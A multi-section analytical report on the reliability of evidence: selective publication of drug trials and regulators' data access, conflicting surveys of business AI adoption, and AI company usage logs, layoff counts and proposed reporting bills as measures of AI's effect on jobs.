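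NICE, which advises the British health service on which treatments to use, was even worse off. Unlike its German counterpart, it had no legal power to demand data from companies, and the medicines regulator did not routinely share the data it received. NICE asked each company's British medical director to confirm that the evidence was complete, but that person might not know about trials run in other countries.

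### How medicine checks its companies

The FDA's files are unusually good evidence because a company that wants to sell a drug in the United States sends the agency its plan for each trial before the trial begins. The plan includes the main outcome and how the company will analyse it, so the company cannot later hide the trial or pick a more flattering outcome. After the trial, the company submits the data on individual patients, and the FDA's statisticians can rerun the analysis. European regulators have traditionally worked from the company's own analysis instead.

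*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) used these files to find out what journals leave out. It searched the medical literature for each of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants that companies had registered with the FDA.

| FDA's verdict on the trial | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
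| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |
| Total | 74 | 48 | 3 | 23 |

Of 51 published antidepressant trials, 48 (94 per cent) reported positive results. The FDA's files covered 74 trials, of which 38 (51 per cent) were positive. The journals also made the drugs look about a third more effective than the FDA's data did. Turner and colleagues could not tell how much of this was due to companies and researchers not submitting failed trials and how much to editors rejecting them.

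In an update of the study, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) describe a later case involving two trials of the antidepressant desvenlafaxine that the FDA judged negative. The company published them only as one combined article, which used a different method from the planned one to fill in results for patients who had dropped out. The article's combined result was statistically significant, but the result was not significant when Turner and colleagues pooled the FDA's figures for the two trials.

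The patient data cannot repair a badly designed trial, however. No statistician can recover a diagnosis of pneumonia that nobody made properly in 1998.

Outside the regulators, medicine's first safeguard is trial registration. A company or university enters a trial in a public register before it starts, so that others can notice if the results never appear. The US register, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000, but few researchers used it until the editors of leading journals announced in 2004 that they would refuse to publish unregistered trials. Registrations rose by 73 per cent within five months. In 2007 Congress made registration a legal requirement for many trials and also required results to be posted.

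Compliance with the results rule is patchy, and the FDA has done little about it. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues note that by 2022 the fines it could have imposed but had not collected exceeded $5 billion. The FDA publishes no running count of who complies, so the Bennett Institute at Oxford University keeps one, *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*. The FDA does write to offenders, most recently to the drug makers Duchesnay and Addex in October 2026 (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

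Companies have a better record when drug approval is at stake. RAPS, the regulatory affairs society, reported in July 2026 that companies had completed the follow-up studies required by or agreed with the FDA for nearly nine in ten newly approved drugs, and that most of the results are public. Publication of failed antidepressant trials has improved too. Of the 15 trials of newer antidepressants that the FDA did not judge positive, 7 appeared in journals with that result plainly stated, compared with about one in ten such trials of older antidepressants. The new rules probably helped, but lawsuits and bad publicity came in the same years, and the sample covers only four drugs.

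Posted trial results are summaries, and relying on summaries was the problem with Tamiflu. Researchers at Germany's equivalent of NICE checked study reports, register entries and journal articles for the same twelve points, such as how a trial assigned its patients and what side effects they had. The study reports gave complete information on 90 per cent of the points, the register entries on 51 per cent and the journal articles on 46 per cent. These figures, from *Access to regulatory data from the European Medicines Agency*, are the best argument for releasing full study reports.

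The EMA announced in 2010 that it would release trial reports. Companies objected that rivals could copy the reports to win approval in countries with weaker protection, according to *Clinical Trial Data Transparency in the EU*, and the agency lets them black out commercial secrets if they can justify doing so. Doshi and colleagues had found no such secrets in the lightly redacted reports they received. The agency began by publishing more than a hundred reports on its website. Citeline's *EMA Looks For Efficiencies For Companies* says the EMA suspended the programme in 2018 and then made an exception only for Covid-19 medicines. Publication resumed with new drugs that the agency's expert committee assessed from September 2023, according to EMA's *Clinical data publication*. The agency planned to cover all new applications and major changes to existing approvals from April 2025, as Castle,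 Blaney and Dirkzwager (2024) explain in *EMA Clinical Data Publication Policy to Cover All New Marketing Authorization Applications*.

Most medicines in use were approved before the policy, and researchers still have to request the reports for these one drug at a time, as the Cochrane team did. The Public Accounts Committee made this complaint in 2014, when it wanted the rules to cover past trials as well as future ones.

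The United States has been trying something similar by publishing the letters in which the FDA tells a company why it will not approve a drug. In October 2026, the agency listed releasing them among its priorities (Studna, 2026, *FDA Releases Transparency Roadmap Outlining Disclosure Priorities Across Drug Development*). A lawyer for Arnold & Porter had argued in June that publishing letters about unapproved drugs breaks the FDA's own regulations. By 12 November the releases appeared to have stopped (Liu, 2026, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*).

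## Surveys of how many firms use AI

Governments, consultancies and investors use surveys to estimate how many businesses use artificial intelligence, because no records show this in the way that trial records, which a drug regulator can order a company to hand over, show the results of a trial. The economists Leland Crane, Michael Green and Paul Soto compared 16 surveys of AI use at work and found rates ranging from about 5 to 40 per cent in mid-2024.

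Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026), a Federal Reserve staff note, extends the comparison to the end of 2025 using three surveys that Allen considers high-quality. In the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, 18 per cent of firms said they used AI. In the Real-Time Population Survey, which covers individuals, 41 per cent of the workforce said they used generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, in their jobs. Executives' answers to the Atlanta Federal Reserve's Survey of Business Uncertainty imply that 78 per cent of American workers have an employer that uses AI. *The state of AI in 2025*, by Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues (2025) for the consultancy McKinsey, reported 88 per cent.

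An official could cite 18 per cent to argue that firms need help adopting AI, or 88 per cent to argue that they have already adopted it and now need rules, even if both figures were reported honestly.

### Counting firms or counting workers

Most American firms are tiny, and most Americans work for large ones. Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9 per cent of all firms and employ 56 per cent of the workforce. An adoption rate therefore depends on whether the statistician counts every firm once (a firm-weighted rate) or counts each firm in proportion to its staff (an employment-weighted rate). The calculation is the same in both cases:

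adoption rate = sum over size classes of (the class's share × the rate in that class)

The table applies it to the real size classes in Allen's note, with invented adoption rates.

| Employees | Share of firms | Share of employment | Invented adoption rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | 95% | 26.6% | 15% |
| 50–99 | 2.6% | 7.6% | 25% |
| 100–249 | 1.5% | 9.7% | 35% |
| 250 or more | 0.9% | 56.2% | 80% |

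Firm-weighted: (0.95 × 15) + (0.026 × 25) + (0.015 × 35) + (0.009 × 80) ≈ 16 per cent

Employment-weighted: (0.266 × 15) + (0.076 × 25) + (0.097 × 35) + (0.562 × 80) ≈ 54 per cent

Both results describe the same economy. The first is useful for questions about businesses, such as how many a new rule on AI would reach. The second shows how many people work at firms that use AI, but not whether they use it themselves.

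In the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), 37 per cent of firms with 250 or more employees reported using AI. That is a smaller share than in the invented example, so weighting changes the official figure by less. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, uses a longer questionnaire that the bureau sent out from November 2025. It reports that 18 per cent of firms used AI, or 32 per cent weighted by employment.

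### The rest of the gap between 18 and 78 per cent

Allen thinks the biggest cause of the gap is who is in each sample and what each survey counts. Weighting and firm size also matter, but the figures below suggest they explain less of the gap. The Atlanta survey and the Census working paper each publish results both ways.

| Who answers | What counts as use | Every firm counted once | Weighted by employment |
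|---|---|---|---|
| Firms (Census Bureau) | The firm uses AI in a business function | 18% | 32% |
| Firms (Census Bureau) | Workers use AI in their tasks | 23% | 41% |
| Executives (Atlanta Fed) | The firm uses large language models | 46% | 54% |
| Executives (Atlanta Fed) | The firm uses any of seven technologies | 69% | 78% |

Even with each firm counted once, 18 per cent reported using AI in the Census survey and 69 per cent in the Atlanta survey. Firm size explains part of the difference, since 27 per cent of the Atlanta replies came from firms with at least 250 employees, against 2 per cent of the Census replies. But if the Atlanta firms had used AI at the rates the Census Bureau found for firms of their size in October 2026, when adoption was higher, about 30 per cent would have said yes, less than half the share that did.

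Much of the remainder comes from the definition of AI. The Atlanta survey lists seven technologies, including robotics, autonomous vehicles and data processing with machine learning. A firm that has used software for ten years to predict demand can therefore count as using AI. Restricting the question to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, cuts the weighted rate from 78 to 54 per cent.

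Who answers the survey also matters. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries and found that 69 per cent of firms use AI. According to Allen, they argue that executives are in the best position to know. Some Census survey respondents certainly do not know, but most of them say so. About 10 or 11 per cent chose "do not know" in late 2025. Even if all of them worked for firms that use AI, the official rate would have been about 29 per cent.

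A harder problem is AI use that neither the manager nor the person completing the survey has noticed. In the Census working paper, firms where workers use AI in their tasks account for 41 per cent of employment. In the Real-Time Population Survey, 41 per cent of workers say they use generative AI. Both figures can be right only if nearly everyone at those firms uses it. That is hard to believe, even allowing for the government staff and self-employed people in the worker survey. Either firms miss much of their employees' AI use or workers overstate it. Allen doubted that such hidden use still explains much of the gap, but he wrote before the bureau published the results of its longer questionnaire.

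He also suggests that people may give the fashionable answer. When chatbots were new, staff may have kept quiet about using them because employers worried about security. Senior managers may now feel pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency, which would raise the figures in any survey of executives. There is little evidence for either effect. Yotzov and colleagues found that executives expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over three years and to cut jobs, while employees expect it to add jobs. This difference in outlook may affect their answers about use. But nine in ten of the same executives reported no effect on employment or productivity so far, and people who wanted to impress an interviewer would probably have claimed some.

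### The Census Bureau changes one phrase

From September 2023 the Census Bureau's official survey asked firms whether they had used AI in "producing goods or services" in the last two weeks. Its statisticians chose this narrow phrase to capture significant use. A bakery that used a chatbot only to write its adverts would have been correct to answer no.

On 17 November 2025 the bureau began asking whether a firm used AI in "any of its business functions", and the rate rose from about 10 to 17 per cent. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) treats this as a natural experiment, a case where one condition changes and the others stay the same. The sampling and weighting methods were unchanged, although a government shutdown had stopped data collection for the previous six weeks. Adoption under the old wording had risen by 3.9 points in a year, so six weeks of normal growth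 would have added less than half a point. Nearly all of the jump therefore came from the new wording.

The increase varied by industry. In manufacturing the rate rose by 7.5 points, to about two and a half times its old level. In professional services, which includes lawyers and accountants, it rose by 10.6 points from a much higher base. Factories were apparently using AI mostly in the office, although one would expect the phrase "producing goods" to fit them best.

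So the official figure had misled many readers. Worker surveys put AI use at 35 to 40 per cent while the Census survey put business adoption at 5 to 7 per cent, and several early papers concluded that AI was spreading slowly among firms. In September 2025 the investment company Apollo Global Management used the Census data for a chart headed "AI Adoption Rate Trending Down for Large Companies". The programmer Willison (2026) updated the chart a year later in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*. The rate for firms with at least 250 employees was about 12 per cent when Apollo drew its chart. Under the broader question, it was about 30 per cent in February 2026 and 40.7 per cent in October.

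A Census economist who worked on the survey told Ramp, a company that sells payment cards and expense software to businesses, that by adopting the new wording the bureau was giving up its ability to track growth since 2023. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* supports the change anyway, arguing that back-office uses matter as much as production. Ramp publishes its own adoption index, and the new question brought the official rate closer to it. Still, the bureau announced the new wording and left a gap in its data for the weeks it had missed, so chart makers could see where the old series ended. The International Federation of Robotics gave readers no such notice when it cut its figure for China's robot density by two thirds.

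The question was reworded again within a year. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), President Trump signed an order on 29 September 2026 replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Since 19 October the Census form has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI", with the former name in brackets and a new list of examples. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a page by a consultant who tabulates the results, puts AI use in healthcare at 24.6 per cent in the last survey under the old name and at 24.2 and 25.0 per cent in the first two under the new one.

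The rate had been rising by about 0.3 points every two weeks, so those two surveys should have shown roughly 24.9 and 25.2 per cent. The actual results differ from these figures by too little to rule out chance. The name could still have had an effect, because the bureau changed the examples at the same time. An odd name could have put some firms off while better examples reminded others of their software, and the two effects could have cancelled out.

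### Why European firms seemed to be ahead

Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, coordinates a survey of firms in 32 countries. Firms with at least ten employees report whether they use any of eight listed technologies, such as speech recognition and text generation, for any purpose. About 4 per cent of firms in the EU use AI in production. The rate for any purpose is on average five times higher, or roughly 20 per cent. Among European firms that use AI, 35 per cent use it for marketing and sales and about 21 per cent for production.

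Surveys of workers showed more AI use in America than in Europe, while surveys of firms showed the reverse, because the American survey of firms asked only about AI used in production. The St. Louis Fed's economists used the European ratio of all AI use to use in production to estimate what a broader question would find in the United States. Their estimate was 34 per cent for early 2025, when the production rate was 7 per cent, and 45 per cent for October, when it was 10 per cent.

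The new Census question produced a rate of 17 percent. The economists suggest that a list of eight technologies reminds firms of things that a single question with a few examples does not. That is plausible, since both of the bureau's longer questionnaires also found higher rates than its core question. The economists also checked whether Eurostat's exclusion of very small firms explained the gap, and found that it made little difference. Three of them run the generative AI questions in the worker survey, so they had some reason to welcome an explanation that made the firm surveys wrong. The rise from 10 to 17 percent confirms their main point, but the new rate was still 17 to 28 points below what the European ratio implied, which suggests that a ratio from one continent is a poor guide to another.

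Eurostat's estimate that roughly 20 per cent of firms use AI and the latest American estimate of 25 per cent are based on different survey questions, so the American lead could grow or vanish if one agency used the other's questionnaire.

### What a margin of error leaves out

When a survey comes with a margin of error, the margin usually covers only sampling error, the chance that the people who were asked differ from everybody else. For a simple random sample, the usual 95 per cent margin is:

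margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

If 18 per cent of firms say yes, the margin of error is about half a percentage point with 20,000 replies and about six points with 150. The Census Bureau gets around 20,000 replies to each survey, but when it changed the wording of its question, the result moved by seven points. That is more than the margin of error for 150 replies, and a sample ten times larger would not have reduced the shift.

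The U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026) warns that the survey's standard errors "do not measure any systematic biases" and that the bureau has no direct measurement of other kinds of error. One possible source of error is nonresponse. The bureau contacts about 200,000 businesses for each survey, but replies are voluntary and roughly nine in ten businesses do not answer. The bureau gives extra weight to those that do, so that each state, industry and size class counts for its proper share. For example, if few small restaurants reply, each one that does counts for more.

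Weighting cannot correct for differences between firms that respond and similar firms that don't. If firms that use AI were more likely to respond, the estimated rate of AI use would be too high. But AI is only one subject on a general 24-question form that also covers things like hiring and demand, so enthusiasm for AI probably has little effect on who responds. This bias is a greater risk in a survey devoted to AI.

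### McKinsey's 88 per cent

McKinsey surveyed 1,993 people between 25 June and 29 July 2025, and 88 per cent said that their organisations regularly used AI in at least one business function. The respondents came from 105 countries, according to PPC Land's *Most companies still pilot AI programs despite widespread adoption*. The 88 per cent is a share of respondents, not of companies, so a bank with two respondents would count twice.

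*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of firms using AI at 89 per cent, but its 1,719 respondents were far from typical of business. Over a third worked for organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion. At least 1,490, or about 87 per cent, used AI in their own jobs, compared with 41 per cent who used generative AI in the American worker survey six months earlier. Of these AI users, 654 held the most senior posts, such as chief executive. The results give more weight to countries with larger economies, as *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) notes, but that adjusts for where people live, not for the mix of large and small companies.

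The closest official comparison is with very large American firms in information, finance and professional services. In the Census working paper, 50 to 60 per cent of these firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, or 60 to 70 per cent weighted by employment. McKinsey's figure is well above this, even though its respondents tend to work for the same kind of company. Part of the gap is probably because a manager at any level may understand "use" more broadly. The difference in countries may also contribute, since the Census figures cover only the United States.

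McKinsey also presents a history. McKinsey's *AI at work but not at scale* (2025) shows a line that climbs from 20 per cent in 2017 to 88 in 2025. A footnote explains that the definition changed along the way:

| Years | What McKinsey counted |
|---|---|
| 2017 | AI in a core part of the business, or at scale |
| 2018–19 | At least one AI capability built into processes or products |
| 2020–24 | AI adopted in at least one function |
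| 2025–26 | Regular use of AI in at least one function |

The biggest early jump, from 20 to 47 per cent between 2017 and 2018, came in the year McKinsey loosened its definition, as in the Census survey. The latest change, from "adopted" to "regular use", made the definition stricter, and the rate still rose from 78 to 88 per cent, so that rise is probably real among the kind of people McKinsey asks. The one-point rise to 89 per cent in 2026 is smaller than the sampling error of about one and a half points.

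The same report also contains figures much lower than the headline one. Of the organisations using AI in 2025, 32 per cent were experimenting, 30 per cent were running pilots and only 7 per cent had fully scaled it. McKinsey deserves credit for publishing these figures, though they also suit its business. A consultancy benefits when executives believe that nearly all their competitors use AI and learn that most of them have yet to profit from it.

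### Investors' surveys and card payments

Some investors also survey the companies that buy AI, and they have a more direct interest in the results. Menlo Ventures holds a stake in Anthropic, and Andreessen Horowitz holds one in OpenAI. A finding that business customers prefer the developer an investor backs can raise the value of that investor's shares. Small samples also make the results less reliable. With 150 replies, the margin of error on a share of 30 per cent is about seven percentage points, so a survey that puts one developer at 30 per cent and a rival at 25 cannot show which is ahead.

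Investors in AI companies do not always pick the most flattering figure for AI use. Benaich, whose firm Air Street Capital invests in such companies, set McKinsey's figure beside the Census Bureau's 19.8 per cent for spring 2026 and warned that the two cannot be averaged. A comparison like this helps readers judge an investor's survey, as does a list of the people invited to take part.

Payment records measure AI adoption without relying on firms' own reports. Ramp's data cover more than 85,000 American businesses, and it counts a business as an adopter in any month when that business pays an AI company through Ramp. By this measure, 55.9 per cent used AI in September 2026. The records also show which developer a company pays, so they can be used to check investors' surveys. Anthropic's share grew quickly in early 2026, and by October more Ramp customers paid for Anthropic than for any other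 provider.

But Ramp's index misses free tools, AI features inside other software and anything bought on another card, so it should be lower than a survey that counts any use at all. Instead it is more than twice the Census Bureau's rate of about 24 per cent for the same month. A business that pays for AI nearly always uses it, so both figures could describe American business as a whole only if the Census survey missed more than half of all users. More likely, Ramp's customers are unusual, because firms that manage their spending with new software are probably also quick to buy AI.

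### Company figures on official websites

In October 2026 the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis added 14 of Ramp's series to FRED, its free public database, where economists and journalists look up unemployment and inflation. The bank correctly labelled the series as adoption by "Ramp Businesses", but its blog post announcing them, *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), reported that "more than half of all businesses" paid for an AI product or service. That figure covers only Ramp's customers. The post credits the index and lists some of its gaps, but refers readers to the notes under the graphs for how well the index represents the country. Four months earlier the bank had published its economists' account of how much a survey's result depends on its question.

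Anyone who copies that sentence now cites a central bank for a card company's customer data. A congressional commission gave the robot density figure of 470 authority in much the same way, by repeating it.

Official analysis also uses company figures in smaller ways. To support the claim that many employees used AI without their managers' knowledge or approval, Allen's note cites one survey from the Conference Board, a business research group, and another from Microsoft and LinkedIn. Microsoft owns LinkedIn and sells AI tools to employers, who may well buy an approved tool if they fear that staff are using unapproved ones. Allen uses the claim only to consider why surveys disagree, and then plays it down, so it matters little to the note's argument.

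A trade body has more to gain from a claim about AI's effects. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, claims in *Empowering Small Business* (2026) that "AI use is leading to small business job growth". Growing firms both hire people and buy new software, so a survey that finds AI users hiring cannot show that AI led to the hiring. Similarly, Spanish manufacturers that bought robots were doing better than their rivals before they did so. A legislator who opposes limits on AI could still find the claim useful.

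The British government has paid for its own survey, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026), which combines a questionnaire with in-depth interviews. It covers the proportion of businesses using AI, how often they use it, what percentage of their staff use it and how much they spend on it. A headline adoption rate would count a firm where one employee tries a chatbot the same as a firm that runs its accounts on AI, but answers to the other questions can help distinguish them.

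## AI company usage logs and layoff counts as evidence on jobs

Surveys of AI use depend on what people know and are willing to report, but AI companies have the conversations themselves. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, have published studies of what their customers ask for. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm employers pay to help laid-off staff find new jobs, counts the job cuts that employers blame on AI. Official US statistics cover neither subject in this much detail, though several bills in Congress would change that.

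### How a conversation becomes a statistic

In *Economic primitives*, the January edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) describes asking Claude a fixed set of questions about anonymised transcripts. The questions cover the user's skill, the task's difficulty, how much freedom Claude had, whether it succeeded, and whether the purpose was work, study or personal. The company then assigns each work task to the occupation that typically performs it, so a florist's request for an advertising slogan would count as marketing.

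The June edition, Anthropic (2026), adds a classifier that labels what each conversation produced. It found an output in 93 per cent of conversations in the chat service and in Cowork, a tool for longer tasks. The most common were explanations (17 per cent), documents and reports (15 per cent) and guidance (11 per cent). Personal use made up about 35 per cent of conversations on weekdays and just under half at weekends. People handed over more of the work in Claude Code, the company's programming tool, where the median session that produced a blog post or article contained a single human prompt, compared with 13 rounds of exchange in the median chat that produced one.

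OpenAI's economists and outside co-authors used a similar method in *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025). They ran classifiers over about a million conversations without reading any, and checked the labels against human judgements on a public collection of chats. More than 70 per cent of messages in mid-2025 were unrelated to work. Writing was the most common use at work, and only about 4 per cent of all messages were about programming.

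In Anthropic's June data, code and technical work accounted for about a sixth of conversations, even excluding Claude Code. The two studies are a year apart and use different categories, but the gap probably reflects differences between the companies' customers more than the difference in dates. A minister who treated either company's usage data as representative of the whole country would get a different picture of the economy depending on which company's data they used.

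### What the logs leave out

The logs do not record what users do for a living. In April 2026 Anthropic began a survey of its users and linked the answers of about 9,700 of them to samples of their sessions. Managers made up 23 per cent of respondents, but management tasks accounted for only 4 per cent of sessions. Anthropic suggests that managers use Claude for things other than managing. If so, the occupation associated with a task does not reliably indicate the user's occupation. OpenAI got a little further in identifying users' occupations by matching some accounts to public information about people's jobs.

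A transcript also doesn't show whether anyone used the result. A user may thank Claude for a contract clause that a lawyer later rejects. Anthropic measures success by having Claude assess the conversation, so an AI model grades work done by a model of the same family.

The index also leaves out companies that use Claude through another firm's service, because its business data covers only traffic that reaches Anthropic directly. Comparing editions is risky because each earlier report used a seven-day sample, such as 5 to 12 February for Anthropic (2026), *Learning curves*, while the June edition samples continuously.

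The hardest inference is from AI use to its effect on employment. Anthropic reports that conversations matched to the highest-paid third of occupations contain 1.34 times as much output per turn as those matched to the lowest-paid third, and 1.53 times as many user turns. It takes this as a sign that AI supports workers in valuable tasks more than it displaces them. But a user who is busy with Claude may be doing work that a colleague used to do, and that colleague would not appear in the log. Anthropic accepts the general point, and expects economic effects to be visible in employment and productivity figures as much as in its usage data.

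The linked survey's evidence on jobs is limited to expectations. Ten per cent of respondents thought it likely or very likely that they would lose their job within a year, and 38 per cent of those gave AI as the reason, or roughly 4 per cent of the sample. Respondents were more worried about their junior colleagues. Women made up 12 per cent of the linked sample, and about 30 per cent of respondents had computing or mathematical jobs, compared with 4 per cent of American workers. Anthropic states that the survey does not represent the general population.

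### The companies' case, and what outsiders can check

In *Economics*, Anthropic says it aims to produce reliable data to guide policy, and in the March edition it adds that researchers and policymakers need time to prepare. The company is right about speed. The Census Bureau took more than two years to broaden a survey question that covered only AI used in production, whereas Anthropic can now see use by the hour. Some of Anthropic's findings also match familiar patterns. Tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the American filing deadline, as on an average day in May, and requests for recipes peak at about 6 p.m. The classifiers evidently pick up real differences between subjects, though recognising a tax question is much easier than judging whether Claude answered it well.

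Anthropic's public website shows the results by occupation and by US state, and the company has released aggregate data and code with its reports. Outsiders can therefore redo the calculations that follow classification, but they cannot relabel the conversations, which are rightly kept private. An independent researcher could find a mistake in a chart but would struggle to notice if the classifier had labelled half the bookkeeping conversations as software work.

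Senators Mark Warner and Ted Budd proposed in April 2026 that the government publish statistics from AI usage logs. The U.S. Senate's *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026* (2026) would let AI companies and their large customers send the Labor Department usage totals by type of task, place and age group. The department would set the categories, combine the submissions and publish them without naming the contributors. Common categories would remove one of the main obstacles to comparing usage data from Claude and ChatGPT.

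The safeguards for companies are generous, however. Taking part would be voluntary, and agencies could not hold a company's absence against it. The submissions would be exempt from freedom of information requests. The department could go to court only over a knowing and wilful misrepresentation, not over an honest misclassification. Anonymity would mean little if only one or two companies took part, and the bill sets no minimum like the robot federation's four-company rule.

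The bill's opening findings also state as fact that AI's most immediate effects come through changes to tasks and skills "rather than through the wholesale elimination of occupations", and that AI is raising productivity. Both claims may turn out to be true, but the purpose of a public database would be to test them.

### How Challenger counts job cuts

Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts the job cuts that US employers announce and sorts them by the reason the employer gives. It has listed AI as a separate reason since 2023. Giella's *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (2026) reports that employers had blamed AI for 142,393 cuts through November 2026, or 21 per cent of the year's total. The number was 54,694 at the same point in 2025. 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese financial news brief, puts the total since 2023 at 214,218.

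AI's share of announced job cuts can grow because the total shrinks. The total fell by 41 per cent, from 1,170,821 to 692,510, according to the firm's own account (Blumenfeld 2026, *Challenger Report*). Well over half of that fall came from government, where cuts dropped by 92 per cent after the federal dismissals of 2025. But leaving government out of both years makes little difference to the trend, as AI's share still rises from about 6 to 21 per cent if none of the AI cuts were in government.

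The monthly figures need more careful interpretation. Employers attributed 20,992 job cuts to AI in November, more than sixteen times October's number. That month, Procter & Gamble announced that it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 per cent by 2030, partly through automation. Consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts in November, against 2,304 a year earlier, and Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, had the most of any state. The company's four-year plan probably accounted for much of the November increase, and the jobs may go slowly, by means other than layoffs, or not at all.

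The counts are also small compared with total layoffs. American employers laid off or discharged about 1.7 million people a month in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. At that rate, the cuts blamed on AI in eleven months of 2026 come to less than 1 per cent of all layoffs and discharges over the same period. Challenger counts only announced cuts, however, and most small employers never announce theirs.

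The firm sells help for people who lose their jobs, so it gains from the publicity its monthly layoff figure brings, but that gives it no obvious reason to favour AI over other causes. The employer's explanation is doubtful, because the firm records it but cannot test it. In October, Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reported that, according to Challenger and the labour-data firm Lightcast, a plan citing AI must name the work that AI changes, which is a useful test for readers too.

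### Why New York's employers ticked no boxes

States require large employers to give notice of mass layoffs, under laws known as WARN acts. In March 2025 New York added a question to its form that asks whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. An employer that ticks the box must name the technology. A year later more than 160 companies had filed notices and none had cited AI or automation, according to the National Law Review.

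Employers have reason to cite AI when they explain job cuts to shareholders, but not when they report them to the state. Weak demand or careless hiring reflects badly on management, while AI suggests that the company will soon do the same work for less. On a state form, ticking the AI box gains the employer nothing and may attract attention from unions, reporters and legislators. Leaving it empty carries little risk. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that until the state explains what counts and whether an answer is mandatory, "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox".

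There is also an innocent explanation. An announcement to investors can describe plans for 2030, whereas a notice concerns particular people who will leave within months, possibly before the software works. And 160 companies is not a large number. If AI or automation had really contributed to layoffs at a share *p* of them, and all of them had answered honestly, then:

chance that nobody ticks the box = (1 − *p*)^160

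If 1 per cent of the employers had cut jobs because of automation, the chance of 160 honest blanks would be about 20 per cent. At 2 per cent it would be about 4 per cent, and at 5 per cent less than one in 3,000. Employers blamed AI for about 5 per cent of the cuts Challenger counted in the first eleven months of 2025, but that is a share of jobs, not employers, and a few big employers could have made all of those cuts. The two sources therefore contradict each other less for that year than they seem to. Under-reporting still seems more likely than 160 honest blanks, because the question covers every kind of automation, including machinery without AI.

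Other states are trying the same approach. Connecticut's rules took effect in October 2026. California's governor signed a law on 30 September requiring employers to disclose when AI or other automated technology causes a mass layoff, according to *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*, a summary by the law firm Littler. The law does not change existing penalties. From July 2027 it will also require the state to publish quarterly totals, Giella reports. New York's legislature has passed a broader measure that would require businesses with more than 50 employees to report every year on AI's effect on hiring (Post-Journal, *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement*, 2026). Its supporters were still asking the governor to sign it in August (New York State Senate, *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act*, 2026).

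### The Hawley–Warner bill

Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced a national version, the *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025), on 5 November 2025. It would require listed companies and federal agencies to report to the Labor Department within 30 days of the end of each quarter. They would report how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained, and how many vacant posts they had decided not to fill, for reasons "substantially due" to AI. The department would decide which private companies to include, and would publish the results and underlying data on the Bureau of Labor Statistics website.

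The bill's best idea is to count unfilled posts, since a company that stops hiring makes no announcement and files no notice. But the bill doesn't define "substantially due" and sets no penalty for a wrong or missing answer. More employers would have to answer New York's question, and more often, but they would have similar reasons to answer no. *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts*, a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), also questions whether anyone can reliably attribute a layoff to AI. If a bank installs a chatbot, loses customers and reorganises its call centre in the same year, its own managers may not know which of these caused the job losses.

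Hawley defended the bill by saying that "experts project" unemployment of 10 to 20 per cent within five years. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the same range to Axios in May 2025, so the main number in the case for measuring AI's effect on jobs seems to have come from an AI company.

The Senate referred the bill to its labour committee, and members of the House introduced their own version, the *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), on 18 June 2026. In early December, Giella still listed both bills as only introduced. A rival bill from Senator Jim Banks would add questions on AI to federal surveys and require employers to disclose whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff.

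### What payroll records add

Payroll records avoid the problem of motive because they don't depend on employers' stated reasons for cutting jobs. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University used records from ADP, the largest American payroll processor, to compare the occupations most and least exposed to AI within the same firms. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13 per cent relative to the least exposed since late 2022. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such fall.

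This points the same way as Challenger's count but describes a different event. Liya Palagashvili, of the Mercatus think tank, told a Senate subcommittee in July 2026 that the data on young workers in fields exposed to AI fit slower hiring better than layoffs, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026). She added that some of the slowdown may have begun before the main generative AI models came out, which would point to other causes, and that early evidence did not yet show broad job losses from AI. If she is right, a count of announced layoffs misses most of what has happened so far and overstates AI's part in the layoffs it records.

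*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that junior posts made up a smaller share of the company's technical hiring as AI agents spread through it. By August, interactive agents were working six hours for every hour worked by employees. The study was possible because Anthropic holds both the usage logs and the personnel records, which no outside researcher has for other firms. But a company that builds AI is an extreme case, and a growing company can hire as many junior staff as before even if their share of hiring falls.

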